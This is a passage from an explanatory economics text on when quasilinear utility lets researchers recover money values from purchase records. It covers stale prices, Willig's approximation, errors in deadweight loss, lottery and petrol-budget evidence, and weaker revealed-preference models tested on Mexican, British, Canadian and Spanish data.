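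The method works even when the mistakes are as costly as they can be in this model. Lanier and colleagues suppose that prices drift back towards a long-run average, and let α measure how much of a price's distance from that average carries over to the next period. A consumer who is k periods out of date then loses a share

1 − α^k

of what they could save by responding to prices. If α is 0.9, being one period behind costs 10% of the saving, and being six periods behind costs 47%. In the sugar example α is zero, because last week's price says nothing about this week's. The buyer therefore loses the whole saving, 0.375 shillings a week, yet we can still recover their values.

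Two other kinds of consumer meet the condition. One notices the current price only some of the time and otherwise keeps the last price they had in mind. The other guesses the current price by drawing at random from the prices that usually follow an old one.

Outdated prices satisfy the condition only if prices have no trend. If all prices rise by 2% a month, a buyer who relies on three-month-old prices without allowing for inflation will think sugar is about 6% cheaper than it is. Their perceived prices will be too low on average.

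This kind of error can be impossible to detect from purchases. Suppose shops add a 10% tax at the till and the sugar buyer always forgets it. At a full price of p, the buyer acts as if the price were p/1.1 and buys 1.21/p² pounds. A buyer who knew the full price and valued x pounds of sugar at 2.2√x would buy the same amounts. The record therefore passes the test with no waste, even though we overstate every difference in value by 10%.

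The condition also fails if people remember prices as less variable than they are. Suppose the buyer remembers a price halfway between the current one and the average of 0.75. When sugar costs 1 shilling, they act as if it cost 0.875 and buy about 1.31 pounds. When it costs 0.5, they act as if it cost 0.625 and buy 2.56 pounds. This record passes too. With enough such purchases, we would conclude that a little more sugar is worth 1 shilling a pound to someone who has 1.31 pounds, when it is really worth 0.875. For someone who has 2.56 pounds, we would conclude that it is worth 0.5, when it is really worth 0.625.

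The condition seems most reasonable for something like electricity, if the price goes up and down without a trend and households learn it from last month's bill. It is harder to defend for groceries with the price on the shelf. Someone who buys the wrong amount there has more likely acted on impulse, stocked up during a sale or changed their tastes, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases.

A short record of purchases can mislead even when the condition holds. Suppose sugar cost 1 shilling a pound last week and costs 0.5 this week and next. The buyer who is a week behind on prices buys one pound this week and four next week, both at 0.5. These two purchases pass the test and imply that the three extra pounds are worth exactly 1.5 shillings to the buyer, although their true value is 2. A researcher would have to ask buyers what they think things cost to find out whether they have the prices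 right.

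## How large are income effects, and how far do they mislead?

The values we recovered from purchases are right only if λ, the marginal utility of money, is constant. It usually isn't exactly constant, since people buy more of most goods as they get richer. Economists who assume quasilinear utility anyway usually argue that income effects are small when the purchase is small. How good this defence is depends on what we want to measure.

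### Willig's approximation

The best-known version of the defence comes from an article that Robert Willig published in 1976. Under quasilinear utility, the compensating variation (CV), the equivalent variation (EV) and the change in consumer surplus (ΔCS) are equal. With income effects they differ, and Willig showed that for a change in one price

(ΔCS − CV)/ΔCS ≈ (EV − ΔCS)/ΔCS ≈ η ΔCS/(2I),

where I is income and η is the income elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when income rises by 1%.

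Suppose the price falls gradually and at each step we take away whatever the consumer has gained so far. If they have gained an amount a, in shillings, taking it away cuts their purchases by a fraction of about ηa/I. Since a grows from zero to ΔCS, it averages about half of ΔCS. The total we take away, which is CV, therefore falls short of ΔCS by a fraction of about ηΔCS/(2I).

We can check the formula on the Cobb–Douglas consumer who had 2 shillings and always spent half on sugar. Their income elasticity is 1, and ΔCS was about 0.69 when the price halved, so the formula predicts a gap of 0.69/4, or 17%. The true gaps are 15% for CV and 20% for EV.

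Suppose a consumer has 1,000 shillings and always spends 1% of them on sugar. When the price halves, ΔCS is 6.93, CV is 6.91 and EV is 6.96. A researcher who treated this consumer as quasilinear would misstate CV and EV by only about a fortieth of a shilling each, or 0.35%, in line with the formula.

*Expected Consumer's Surplus as an Approximate Welfare Measure* points out that when prices are uncertain, the change in average surplus equals what the consumer would pay for the change in prices only if their demand doesn't depend on income and they are also indifferent to risk.

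Willig's method can also go wrong if no utility function could produce the demand function. *Consumer's Surplus Without Apology* (Hanemann 1979), a comment that shares its title with Willig's article, gives several examples. In one, someone with income I buys 1 − p + I pounds of a good at price p. With 1 shilling and a price of 0.5, they buy 1.5 pounds. If the price rises to 0.6, the method implies that they need about 0.153 shillings in compensation. But 0.15 shillings would let them keep buying what they bought before, so they can't need more. The error arises because the demand function has such a strong income effect that the compensated consumer would buy more after the price rise than before it. This consumer spends three-quarters of their income on the good, so the example doesn't undermine studies of tea.

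### A small error in surplus can be a large error in deadweight loss

In 1981, Jerry Hausman objected that economists often want to know the deadweight loss of a tax, not the consumer's whole loss. Deadweight loss is the consumer's loss minus the tax revenue. Because it is small compared with either, a trivial error in measuring the consumer's loss can cause a serious error in the deadweight loss. In Hausman's example, the price of petrol doubled, and ΔCS and CV differed by about 2%.

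Johnson (1983), in *The Imprecision of Traditional Welfare Measures in Empirical Applications*, reworks the example with a 5% tax and elasticities close to Hausman's. Scaled up to a driver who buys 1,000 gallons at $1, the results are:

| | Ordinary demand | Compensated demand |
|---|---|---|
| Gallons bought after the tax | 990 | 992.5 |
| Driver's loss | $49.75 | $49.81 |
| Tax revenue | $49.50 | $49.63 |
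| Deadweight loss | $0.25 | $0.19 |

The driver cuts back by 10 gallons. The quasilinear model treats all 10 as a response to the higher price, but the driver gives up 2.5 of them only because the tax has made them poorer. If we compensated the driver with about $50, they would spend 5% of it on petrol and buy those 2.5 gallons again. The model's estimate of the driver's loss is off by 6 cents, or about 0.1%. Its estimate of deadweight loss is also off by 6 cents, but that is a third of the correct figure.

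Let b be the share of an extra shilling that the consumer spends on the good, and e the price elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. For a small tax, the quasilinear model overstates deadweight loss by a fraction of about

b/(e − b).

For petrol this is 0.05/0.15, or one third. The size of the tax doesn't appear in the formula, so a smaller tax doesn't help. Alston and Larson (1992), in *Precision vs Bias in Choosing Welfare Measures*, make the same point about subsidies. The table below shows the errors for a 10% price rise, with made-up but plausible figures for everything except petrol:

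| | b | e | Error in surplus | Error in deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Petrol | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25% | 33% |
| All food | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.4% | 18% |
| Rent | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 92% |

The income effect is a larger share of the total price response for petrol than for food. People spend less of each extra shilling on petrol, but drivers respond so little to its price that even a modest income effect is a large part of their response.

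Alston and Larson conclude that ignoring income effects is usually acceptable for food in rich countries, where most products take less than 5% of income. In poor countries, where a staple can take a substantial share, the error in deadweight loss could be very large. They also show that the error may not matter for other questions, such as how much people gain when agricultural research makes a crop cheaper to grow. There is no tax revenue to subtract in that case, so we should compare the same error of a few cents with the whole gain.

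Johnson replies to Hausman that we rarely know deadweight loss precisely enough for the correction to matter. If the standard error of each estimated coefficient is 30% of its value, which is respectable for a demand study, the 6-cent gap is only 0.8 of a standard error of the deadweight loss. When Johnson values a whole good instead of a price change, using equally precise coefficients, the 95% range for consumer surplus runs from 1.31 to 2.16, while allowing for income effects moves the average estimate only from 1.564 to 1.567.

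This is a good reason not to take any single estimate too seriously, but it doesn't justify ignoring income effects. Estimation errors tend to cancel across many studies, whereas leaving out income effects always overstates deadweight loss for goods that people buy more of as they get richer. The correction is also easy to calculate if we know b. Alston and Larson simulated the trade-off between bias and imprecision for one common type of demand curve. They found that correcting for income effects was often worthwhile even with a fairly rough estimate of them. Leaving them out was better when that estimate was very imprecise or the estimate of consumer surplus was very precise.

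Deadweight loss and the error from income effects both grow with the square of the price change, so the error doesn't shrink relative to the loss as the price change gets smaller. Weitzman's *Consumer's Surplus as an Exact Approximation When Prices Are Appropriately Deflated* proves that if we first divide prices by a suitable index, the familiar surplus formula is correct up to and including terms in the square of the price change. Like the quasilinear test, a good deflator lets us rely less on the assumption that income effects are absent.

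### Why income effects shrink when there are many goods

Marshall thought that income effects are small when a consumer spends only a small part of income on each good. Vives (1987) proved a version of this in *Small Income Effects*. Under certain assumptions about preferences and prices, if there are n goods, the square root of the sum of their squared income effects is of order 1/√n.

The simplest case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose every good costs 1 shilling and the consumer divides each extra shilling equally among them. Purchases of each good then rise by 1/n, and the list of these increases has length √(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n. The theorem also allows less equal divisions, so with 100 goods and a length of 1/10, the consumer could spend up to a tenth of each extra shilling on a single good.

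It follows that, when one price changes, the percentage error in deadweight loss goes to zero at least as fast as 1/√n, and demand slopes downwards once n is large enough, so there are no Giffen goods. This answers Hausman's objection for goods that are small enough. In the equal case with a price elasticity of 1, the formula above gives an error of 1/(n − 1), or about 1% with 100 goods.

A small share of spending implies a small income effect only under some condition on preferences, because a good that takes little of total spending can still take a large share of extra spending. Someone who spends 1% of their income on wine might spend half of any pay rise on it. Vives's conditions concern the utility function itself, and *A note on small income effects* (Hayashi 2008) replaces them with a condition on only the preference ranking that the function represents. Hayashi also gives a condition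 under which preferences over one good and a composite of many others become quasilinear as the number of others grows. This supports the usual reading of m as purchasing power over everything else.

If a good is so small that it has no income effect at all, the consumer shouldn't care about it, and it makes no sense to ask what they would pay for it. Hayashi (2013), in *Smallness of a commodity and partial equilibrium analysis*, resolves this puzzle by treating willingness to pay as a density, like a rod's weight per centimetre, which is definite even at a single point that weighs nothing. For example, if a consumer divides an income of I equally among n goods, halving one price gives a surplus of I ln 2/n. This goes to zero as n grows, but n times the surplus is always I ln 2. Hayashi shows that willingness to pay, measured this way, has no income effects in the limit.

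One limitation of these theorems is that Vives's result on deadweight loss is about a change in a single price. Rodrigues cites Vives to justify quasilinear utility in the study of Portuguese supermarkets. With almost 30,000 goods, that justification is convincing for a change in the price of one brand of yoghurt. But the data run from 2020 to 2023, and if inflation raises the prices of most foods at once, we need to consider the share of extra income that people spend on food as a whole.

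Second, one more shilling of income can have a tiny effect even when a 10% pay rise does not. The consumer who always spends 1% of their income on sugar buys 10 pounds at 1 shilling a pound when their income is 1,000 shillings. If their income rises to 1,100 and the price to 1.05, they buy about 10.5 pounds. Buying more at a higher price violates the law of demand, and they would do so however small a share of their income went on sugar. A smaller share only makes the violation smaller in money terms. Here the total money pump is about 0.024 shillings, or roughly 0.1% of what they spent on sugar, which is another reason to report the size of a failure and not just whether a record passed.

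### What people do with a windfall

Lotteries are a good way to measure income effects because a win changes someone's wealth without changing prices. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) linked the tax records of US state lottery winners to their earnings. According to a 2023 draft by Golosov and colleagues, they compared the same households before and after a win between 1999 and 2016. Their estimates barely changed when they used later winners as a comparison group.

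For every extra $100 of wealth, households earned about $2.30 less per year. The drop was $1.30 for the poorest quarter and $3.10 for the richest. Golosov and colleagues also spread each prize over the years in which the household would use it. An extra dollar in a given year then reduced earnings by about 50 cents and taxes on those earnings by about 10 cents, which left 60 cents for extra consumption.

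If workers had quasilinear utility, with x as leisure, they would work exactly as much as before and consume all of an extra dollar. These results clearly contradict that for large changes in wealth. The effect seems to vary by country. Golosov and colleagues report that European lottery studies, including the Swedish one by Cesarini and colleagues (2017), find noticeably smaller responses, even on comparable measures. They also argue that earlier US studies understated income effects, which led some economists to build models with income effects close to zero.

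The lottery results are consistent with the data-entry experiment, where the stakes were small. A student could earn at most $27, and at the average rate for lottery winners, an extra $27 would lower a household's earnings by only about 62 cents a year.

Windfalls also affect spending slowly. Andersen, Johannesen and Sheridan, in *Dynamic Spending Responses to Wealth Shocks*, compared bank customers who held similar share portfolios but happened to make different gains. Customers spent about 4% of a gain within a year. At that rate, someone who gains $1,000 spends about $40 more that year. If a tenth of that goes on groceries, their grocery bill rises by about $4.

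But responses depend heavily on whether people have money to draw on. Andersen and colleagues found large differences between households with more and less ready cash. Krueger, Malkov and Perri's *How Do Households Respond to Income Shocks* uses an Italian survey from 1991 to 2016 and finds that when a household's earnings changed, its wealth usually changed a lot and its spending only modestly. Spending responded more in households that owned no business or property. These are the households where we would expect λ to move from month to month.

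### When petrol money isn't like other money

So far we have assumed that λ changes only when people become richer or poorer. In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, Hastings and Shapiro (2013) found that it can change much more than this assumption allows. They studied which grade of petrol 61,494 households chose in 10.5 million purchases at a US grocery chain between 2006 and 2009.

Petrol comes in regular, midgrade and premium. When the price of oil rises, all three go up by about the same amount, so the extra cost of premium hardly changes. Under quasilinear utility, drivers should keep buying the same grade. With ordinary income effects, a few should switch to regular because the higher prices leave them poorer. A typical household bought 1,183 gallons a year, so a rise of $1 a gallon should affect its choice of grade as much as losing about $1,200 of annual income.

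A $1 rise in the price of petrol increased regular's share of petrol purchases by 1.4 percentage points, while a $1,000 fall in a household's total spending increased that share by only 0.08 points. In the main estimates, λ rose 15 times as much when petrol became more expensive as when the household lost the same amount of money in some other way. Between January and June 2008, the price of petrol rose from $2.98 to $4.10 and regular's share rose from 80.2% to 81.6%. Judging by how rich and poor households differ, it would have taken an income loss of almost $100,000 to cause that switch.

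The second half of 2008 is even harder to explain by income. The financial crisis was making people poorer, but the share of regular fell by almost 4 points as petrol became cheaper. Hastings and Shapiro estimated that changes in which cars people drove would account for only 0.03 points per dollar. The best-fitting explanation was that households have a rough budget for petrol and try to keep to it.

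The quasilinear test would barely detect this behaviour. Suppose a driver buys premium when it costs $3.20 and regular costs $3.00, but buys regular when the prices are $4.19 and $4.00. The first choice implies that premium is worth at least 20 cents a gallon more to the driver, and the second implies at most 19 cents more. These choices fail the test, but a trader could gain only 1 cent a gallon from them. If the price gap had stayed at 20 cents, the choices would have passed, because the driver could have been indifferent both times.

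Adding income data would not solve the problem either, because it was the price of petrol that changed λ. Income had little effect on the choice of grade, as quasilinear utility predicts.

It is less clear whether this kind of budgeting spills over into other purchases. Hastings and Shapiro found that petrol prices had no significant effect on which brands of milk and orange juice the households bought, and could rule out an effect as large as the one for petrol. However, in *Revisiting the Income Effect*, Gicheva, Hastings and Villas-Boas found that people ate out less and bought more groceries when petrol prices rose. They interpret this as an income effect on everyday goods. Since people often drive to restaurants, some of it could instead be a cross-price effect, which quasilinear utility allows.

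### Markets estimated with and without income effects

We can test how much the assumption matters in practice by estimating the same market with and without it. Griffith, Nesheim and O'Connell (2018), in *Income effects and the welfare consequences of tax in differentiated product oligopoly*, did this for a tax meant to reduce fat consumption. The products took only a small share of household budgets, so we would expect income effects to be negligible. The supplement to their article compares linear, logarithmic and cubic forms of utility from leftover money. The linear form is quasilinear utility.

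Assuming that utility is linear in money affects the predicted share of a tax that shoppers pay. In a simple logit model, a single-product seller with a small market share charges a mark-up of about 1/λ over cost, where λ is the marginal utility of money. Linear utility makes λ constant, so the mark-up is constant too, and the seller passes on almost the whole tax whatever the data look like. If λ rises as the product gets more expensive, shoppers become more sensitive to price, so the seller cuts the mark-up and bears part of the tax.

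Griffith and colleagues conclude that relaxing the linear form can matter even in such a small market, particularly for working out which households bear the cost. This agrees with Bhattacharya's results on fishing trips. Griffith and colleagues also find that a fixed tax per unit reduced fat consumption more than a tax set as a percentage of the price, but cost consumers more.

The flexible versions may not be capturing income effects in the usual sense. Buying a cheap product can hardly change what a shopper's next shilling is worth. But a curved function of leftover money also lets people become more sensitive to price for other reasons, such as trying to keep to a budget for one kind of good. The linear version would be wrong in either case, but the remedy would be different.

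### When the assumption is safe

The assumption is safest when the good is cheap, the period is short, the price change is small, and the buyer isn't short of cash, and each of these conditions protects against a different error.

Income effects can be ignored for a good if b, the share of an extra shilling of income spent on it, is small. A b as high as 0.05 causes little error in measuring surplus. For measuring deadweight loss, b must also be small compared with the price elasticity, a condition petrol doesn't meet. If several prices change together, b should be the combined share for all of those goods.

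Income effects matter more over longer periods because incomes have more time to change. Suppose the price and income elasticities are both 1. A 20% supermarket discount then affects purchases about ten times as much as a 2% pay rise, so income effects are unlikely to distort what we infer from a few months of grocery records. Over ten years, incomes may rise by 20% or more, which would affect purchases about as much as the discount.

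Small price changes make the error in surplus small, but they don't reduce the percentage error in deadweight loss. Large changes in relative prices are better for testing the model, because they make it easier to distinguish the response to prices from the response to income.

Finally, the consumer must have savings or credit. For a household that runs out of money before payday, even a cheap good can have a large income effect, and Willig's formula does not bound the error if we set I to the household's annual income instead of what it can spend that day.

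## Which weaker assumptions still allow useful inference?

Quasilinear utility requires a constant λ, which several people in our earlier examples don't have, including drivers with a petrol budget and households waiting for payday. Ordinary utility lets λ take any value at any purchase, but then we can't recover what goods are worth in money. Two other models lie between these extremes. *Revealed Price Preference* (Deb, Kitamura, Quah and Stoye, Review of Economic Studies, 2023) lets λ depend on what the consumer buys and spends. A model from household economics lets λ depend on goods that household members share, such as heating.

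### Utility from goods and expenditure

In the model in *Revealed Price Preference*, the consumer chooses the bundle x that maximises

U(x, −p·x),

where U can be any function that falls when the consumer spends more on the same goods. Quasilinear utility is the special case u(x) − p·x.

The Cobb–Douglas consumer, with utility √(x·m) and an income of 2 shillings, also fits the model, because they maximise √(x(2 − p·x)). But if their income rose to 3 shillings, we would need a different U. The model therefore allows income effects only if income stays the same while we observe the purchases. Quasilinear utility doesn't need this condition, because income only adds a constant to utility.

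The model also covers people who don't think about their income when they shop. A driver with a rough petrol budget has a λ that rises with the petrol bill, which is another way for U to depend on expenditure. Deb and colleagues also include consumers who dislike paying more than they expected and those who notice only part of a price change.

### Which prices leave the consumer better off?

Suppose the bundle x^s costs no more at prices p^t than it did at p^s. At p^t, the consumer could buy the same bundle without spending more, so they must be at least as well off. If V(p) is the highest utility they can reach at prices p, then

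V(p^t) ≥ U(x^s, −p^t·x^s) ≥ U(x^s, −p^s·x^s) = V(p^s).

If the bundle costs strictly less at p^t, the consumer is strictly better off there.

In an example from *Revealed Price Preference*, petrol and food each cost 2 at first, and a shopper buys six units of petrol and three of food. Later petrol costs 3 and food costs 1, and the shopper buys five units of petrol and four of food for 19. This bundle would have cost 18 at the first prices, so we can infer that the shopper prefers those prices without knowing how much they value petrol.

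These comparisons must never lead from one set of prices back to itself with a strict step on the way, because V would then be higher than itself. Deb and colleagues call this condition the generalised axiom of price preference, and they prove that any record that satisfies it fits some U. The proof turns the problem into one that Afriat's theorem has already solved. Choose a number M larger than anything the consumer spent, and add money to each bundle as an extra good with a price of 1 and a quantity of M − p^t·x^t. Every enlarged bundle then costs exactly M. At purchase t, the consumer could have afforded the enlarged bundle from purchase s if

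p^t·x^s + M − p^s·x^s ≤ M, or p^t·x^s ≤ p^s·x^s.

This is the condition for preferring prices p^t to p^s. The enlarged record therefore satisfies GARP exactly when the original record passes the price test, and Afriat's theorem then gives us a utility function for goods and money. We don't need to know the consumer's income, because M cancels. If income had changed between purchases, M would have changed too and would not cancel.

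For the enlarged record, Afriat's inequalities are

V^s ≤ V^t + λ^t (p^t − p^s)·x^s.

If every λ^t is 1, these are the inequalities we found for the surplus function S(p). So GARP and the price test both relax quasilinear utility by letting λ vary, GARP in the inequalities for u and the price test in those for S. Any record that satisfies cyclical monotonicity passes both tests.

### Two records from earlier

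The tea and coffee shopper whose three purchases ruled out quasilinear utility passes the price test. Their second bundle cost 11 shillings and would have cost 8 at the first prices. Their third cost 3 and would have cost 2 at the first prices and 3 at the second. The first bundle would have cost more at either of the other prices, and the second would have cost more at the third prices. The comparisons therefore contain no cycle: the shopper was best off at the first prices and at least as well off at the second as at the third.

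The consumer in Sákovics's example fails this test. They first bought B at 3 when A cost 1, then bought A at 1 when B cost 2. The first purchase implies that they strictly prefer the second prices, at which B is cheaper. The second implies that they like the first prices at least as much, since A costs the same at both. The choices also contradict each other in terms of U. The first implies that B for 3 is at least as good as A for 1, but the second implies that A for 1 is at least as good as B for 2, which is better than B for 3.

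These choices satisfy GARP but fail the price test even if λ varies with what the consumer buys and spends. The test still assumes that U was the same on both occasions, so it doesn't settle the case of someone who had run short of cash by the second.

A change in a consumer's budget for one shop can also cause a failure. In another example from *Revealed Price Preference*, a shopper buys 10 units of one good and 20 of another at prices of 1 and 2 dollars. The shop then changes the prices to 2 and 1.50 dollars and gives the shopper a 12-dollar voucher. The shopper buys 20 units of each good, which cost 70 dollars before the voucher. The first bundle costs 50 dollars at either set of prices, while the second would have cost only 60 dollars at the old prices, so the record fails. Subtracting the voucher brings the second bill down to 58 dollars, and the record passes. Twelve dollars is too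 little to matter to someone who thinks about their whole income, so this shopper probably has a separate budget for the shop.

Some records pass the price test but fail GARP. Suppose someone buys two pounds of tea and one of coffee for 5 shillings, when two pounds of coffee would have cost 2. Later they buy two pounds of coffee for 8 shillings, when the first bundle would have cost 6. This violates GARP because each time they could have bought the other bundle for less. It passes the price test because the first prices are revealed to be better than the second, but not the reverse. The choices make sense if their ranking of tea and coffee depends on how much money they have left for other things. GARP, applied to tea and coffee alone, rules this out.

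### What we give up

Doubling a bundle doubles its cost at every set of prices, so it doesn't change which prices make the bundle cheaper. The price test therefore depends only on the proportions in which someone buys goods, and it can't predict how much they will buy at new prices. If there is only one good, everyone passes the test, even someone who buys more sugar whenever its price rises.

The model also doesn't give a bundle a money value, because U has no fixed unit and there is no separate u(x) to measure in shillings. We can tell whether a price change helps the consumer, but to value the gain we have to find how much money would offset it, and the purchases only partly determine that amount.

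The sugar buyer bought one pound when the price was 1 shilling a pound and four pounds when it was 0.5. After the price fell, we could have taken half a shilling from them and they could still have bought their old pound and had as much money left as before. So the compensating variation (CV) is at least 0.5 shillings. At the old price, an extra 2 shillings would have let them buy the new bundle, so the equivalent variation (EV) is at most 2 shillings. Under quasilinear utility CV and EV are equal, so the gain is between 0.5 and 2 shillings. Without that assumption, we have a lower limit for CV and an upper limit for EV.

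A chain of comparisons can raise the lower limit. If prices change from the tea and coffee shopper's third set to their first, the third bundle becomes 1 shilling cheaper, so CV is at least 1. The shopper was also at least as well off at the second prices as at the third, and the second bundle is 3 shillings cheaper at the first prices. We could therefore take 3 shillings from them and leave them no worse off than at the third prices, so CV is at least 3. Deb and colleagues prove that checking all such chains gives the highest lower limit that the record supports.

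### Mexican villages and national surveys

*Revealed Price Preference* applies the test to 2,488 rural Mexican households that bought rice, kidney beans and sugar between 1998 and 2003. Their villages took part in Progresa, a programme that paid cash to poor families, but these households weren't eligible at the time. Sellers gave quantity discounts, so Deb and colleagues compared whole price lists.

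According to the appendix, 83% of the households passed the price test, 95% satisfied GARP and 80% did both. Most failures were small. But each household had only two to five purchases. With two purchases, even a household that ignored prices would pass the quasilinear test half the time, and this weaker test at least as often.

The welfare results are more informative. Among the households that passed, 91% preferred the prices of March 1999 to those of October 1998. The median lower limit for CV was 3.27, compared with median spending of 27.48 on the three foods in October 1998. By November 2000 it had risen to 6.98, about a quarter of that spending. Attanasio and Pastorino had found that the cash payments led sellers to offer larger quantity discounts. This would have helped ineligible households, which were usually better off and bought more.

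Deb and colleagues also used British and Canadian surveys, which interview different households each year. With such data, we can only test whether purchases from different years can be matched so that every imaginary household passes. In Britain, the model failed at the 5% level in only one of 60 tests, which covered overlapping six-year periods from 1975 to 1999. In Canada, four of 72 tests gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, three of them in British Columbia.

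Inconsistent people can go unnoticed in this kind of test. Suppose one person makes the choices in Sákovics's example, B and then A, while another buys A and then B. A survey would record one buyer of each good on both occasions. It would record the same if one person always bought A and the other always bought B, and both of those people would pass the test.

If we accept the model, we can use the surveys to estimate what share of households a price change helped. Deb and colleagues estimate that 90% of households in British Columbia were better off at 2001 prices than at 1998 prices, after correcting for inflation (confidence interval 87.5% to 92.7%).

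### When heating changes the value of money

Household economists often assume that one member can transfer utility to another without loss. Quasilinear utility makes this possible, since a shilling is worth the same to everyone. But it also implies that a richer household buys no more heating than a poorer one. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2015), in *Is utility transferable?*, study a weaker form called generalised quasilinear utility. If z is the bundle of goods the household shares, member i has utility

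λ(z)m_i + u_i(x_i, z),

where x_i is the member's own goods and m_i their own money. The value of money can depend on the shared goods, but it must be the same for every member.

Suppose Ann and Ben have 20 shillings between them, and heating their home costs 4. A shilling is worth 1 to each of them in a cold house and 1.5 in a warm one, because they can spend it on having friends round. If we ignore everything else they buy, their total utility is 20 without heating and 1.5 × 16 = 24 with it. If Ann gives Ben a shilling in the warm house, she loses 1.5 and he gains 1.5, so the total doesn't depend on who has the money. They can therefore agree to heat the house and then decide how to share the 24.

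Heating still has an income effect. With only 8 shillings, Ann and Ben would have a total of 8 without heating and 6 with it, so they would not buy it. They buy heating only if they have at least 12 shillings. Income can affect their private purchases too, but only by changing what they share.

The value of money must be the same for both of them. Suppose instead that warmth raised the value of money to 2 for Ann but left it at 1 for Ben. Heating would raise Ann's utility from 20 to 32 if she had all the money, but lower Ben's from 20 to 16 if he had it all. Whether to heat the house would depend on who had the money. Bergstrom and Cornes proved in 1983 that utility is transferable in an efficient household, one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, only if the members' utilities take the generalised quasilinear form. Each member must also have some money left over.

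To test the model, Cherchye and colleagues use the fact that a household has two reasons to pay for heating: its members enjoy the warmth, and warmth makes their money more valuable. They split the price of each shared good into two parts to match:

1. The part that pays for direct enjoyment, together with the full prices of private goods, must satisfy cyclical monotonicity.
2. The part that pays for a higher λ, applied to the shared goods alone, must satisfy GARP.

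GARP is enough for the second part because the benefit of a higher λ depends on how well off the household is, which the researcher usually doesn't observe. The researcher doesn't observe the split either, so a computer searches for one that works, using only the household's total purchases and a list of the goods its members share. If assigning the whole price to direct enjoyment works, the household also passes the quasilinear test.

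### Spanish households

An earlier working paper, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock (2012), *Is utility transferable?*, applies the test to 1,585 Spanish households, each with eight quarters of spending on 15 kinds of goods. Each was headed by a married couple, with the husband working full time and the wife outside the labour force. The researchers treated energy, household services and cleaning products as shared. No household passed the quasilinear test, but 49% passed the generalised one.

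This is weaker support for the generalised model than it seems. Cherchye and colleagues also simulated households that chose at random, and on average about 60% of them passed, a higher share than among the real households. Random households almost never passed the quasilinear test, so passing it could have given strong evidence for quasilinear utility, but no real household did.

Small errors in the price data could explain the failures. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.6% would be enough to stop us from rejecting the model for the average household that failed the quasilinear test, and 1.6% would be enough for the worst household. The corresponding figures for the generalised test are 0.2% and 1.1%. Cherchye and colleagues conclude that the evidence against quasilinear utility isn't very strong if the prices contain errors. But relative prices may have changed little from quarter to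 quarter, in which case small errors could also stop us from rejecting the model for households that ignored prices. To check this, we would need to know how large an error the random households required.

### How the models compare

| Utility | Data needed | Test | What we can recover | Income effects allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Prices and purchases | GARP | Rankings of bundles | Any |
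| U(x, −expenditure) | Prices corrected for inflation, and purchases at constant real income | No cycle of price preferences contains a strict one | Rankings of prices, and limits on CV and EV | Any, but income must not change during the record |
| Generalised quasilinear | Prices corrected for inflation, purchases, and a list of shared goods | GARP for one part of the shared goods' prices, cyclical monotonicity for everything else | Money values of private goods while the shared goods stay the same | Only through shared goods |
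| Quasilinear | Prices corrected for inflation, and purchases | Cyclical monotonicity | Limits on differences in value, in money | None |

Quasilinear utility is a special case of each of the other three. A consumer can pass both GARP and the price test without having quasilinear utility, as the tea and coffee shopper does.

Ordinary utility over the recorded goods and U(x, −expenditure) are each consistent with some records that the other rules out, so neither model is a special case of the other. Their tests agree if the consumer spends the same amount at every purchase. Castillo and Freer point out that the two models also coincide if we count expenditure as part of what the consumer chooses.

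Generalised quasilinear utility is a special case of ordinary utility if we count leftover money as a good. It is also a special case of U(x, −expenditure), but only if the household's income is constant. Suppose A and B in Sákovics's example are shared goods, and a shilling is worth 1 to a household with A and 1.5 to one with B. With 20 shillings, the household buys B at 3 rather than A at 1, because the 17 shillings left are worth 25.5 with B, while the 19 left after buying A would be worth 19. If it has only 3 shillings when the price of B falls to 2, it buys A, because the 2 shillings left are worth 2 with A, while the 1 left after buying B would be worth 1.5. The household fails the price test, although its preferences are generalised quasilinear and never changed.
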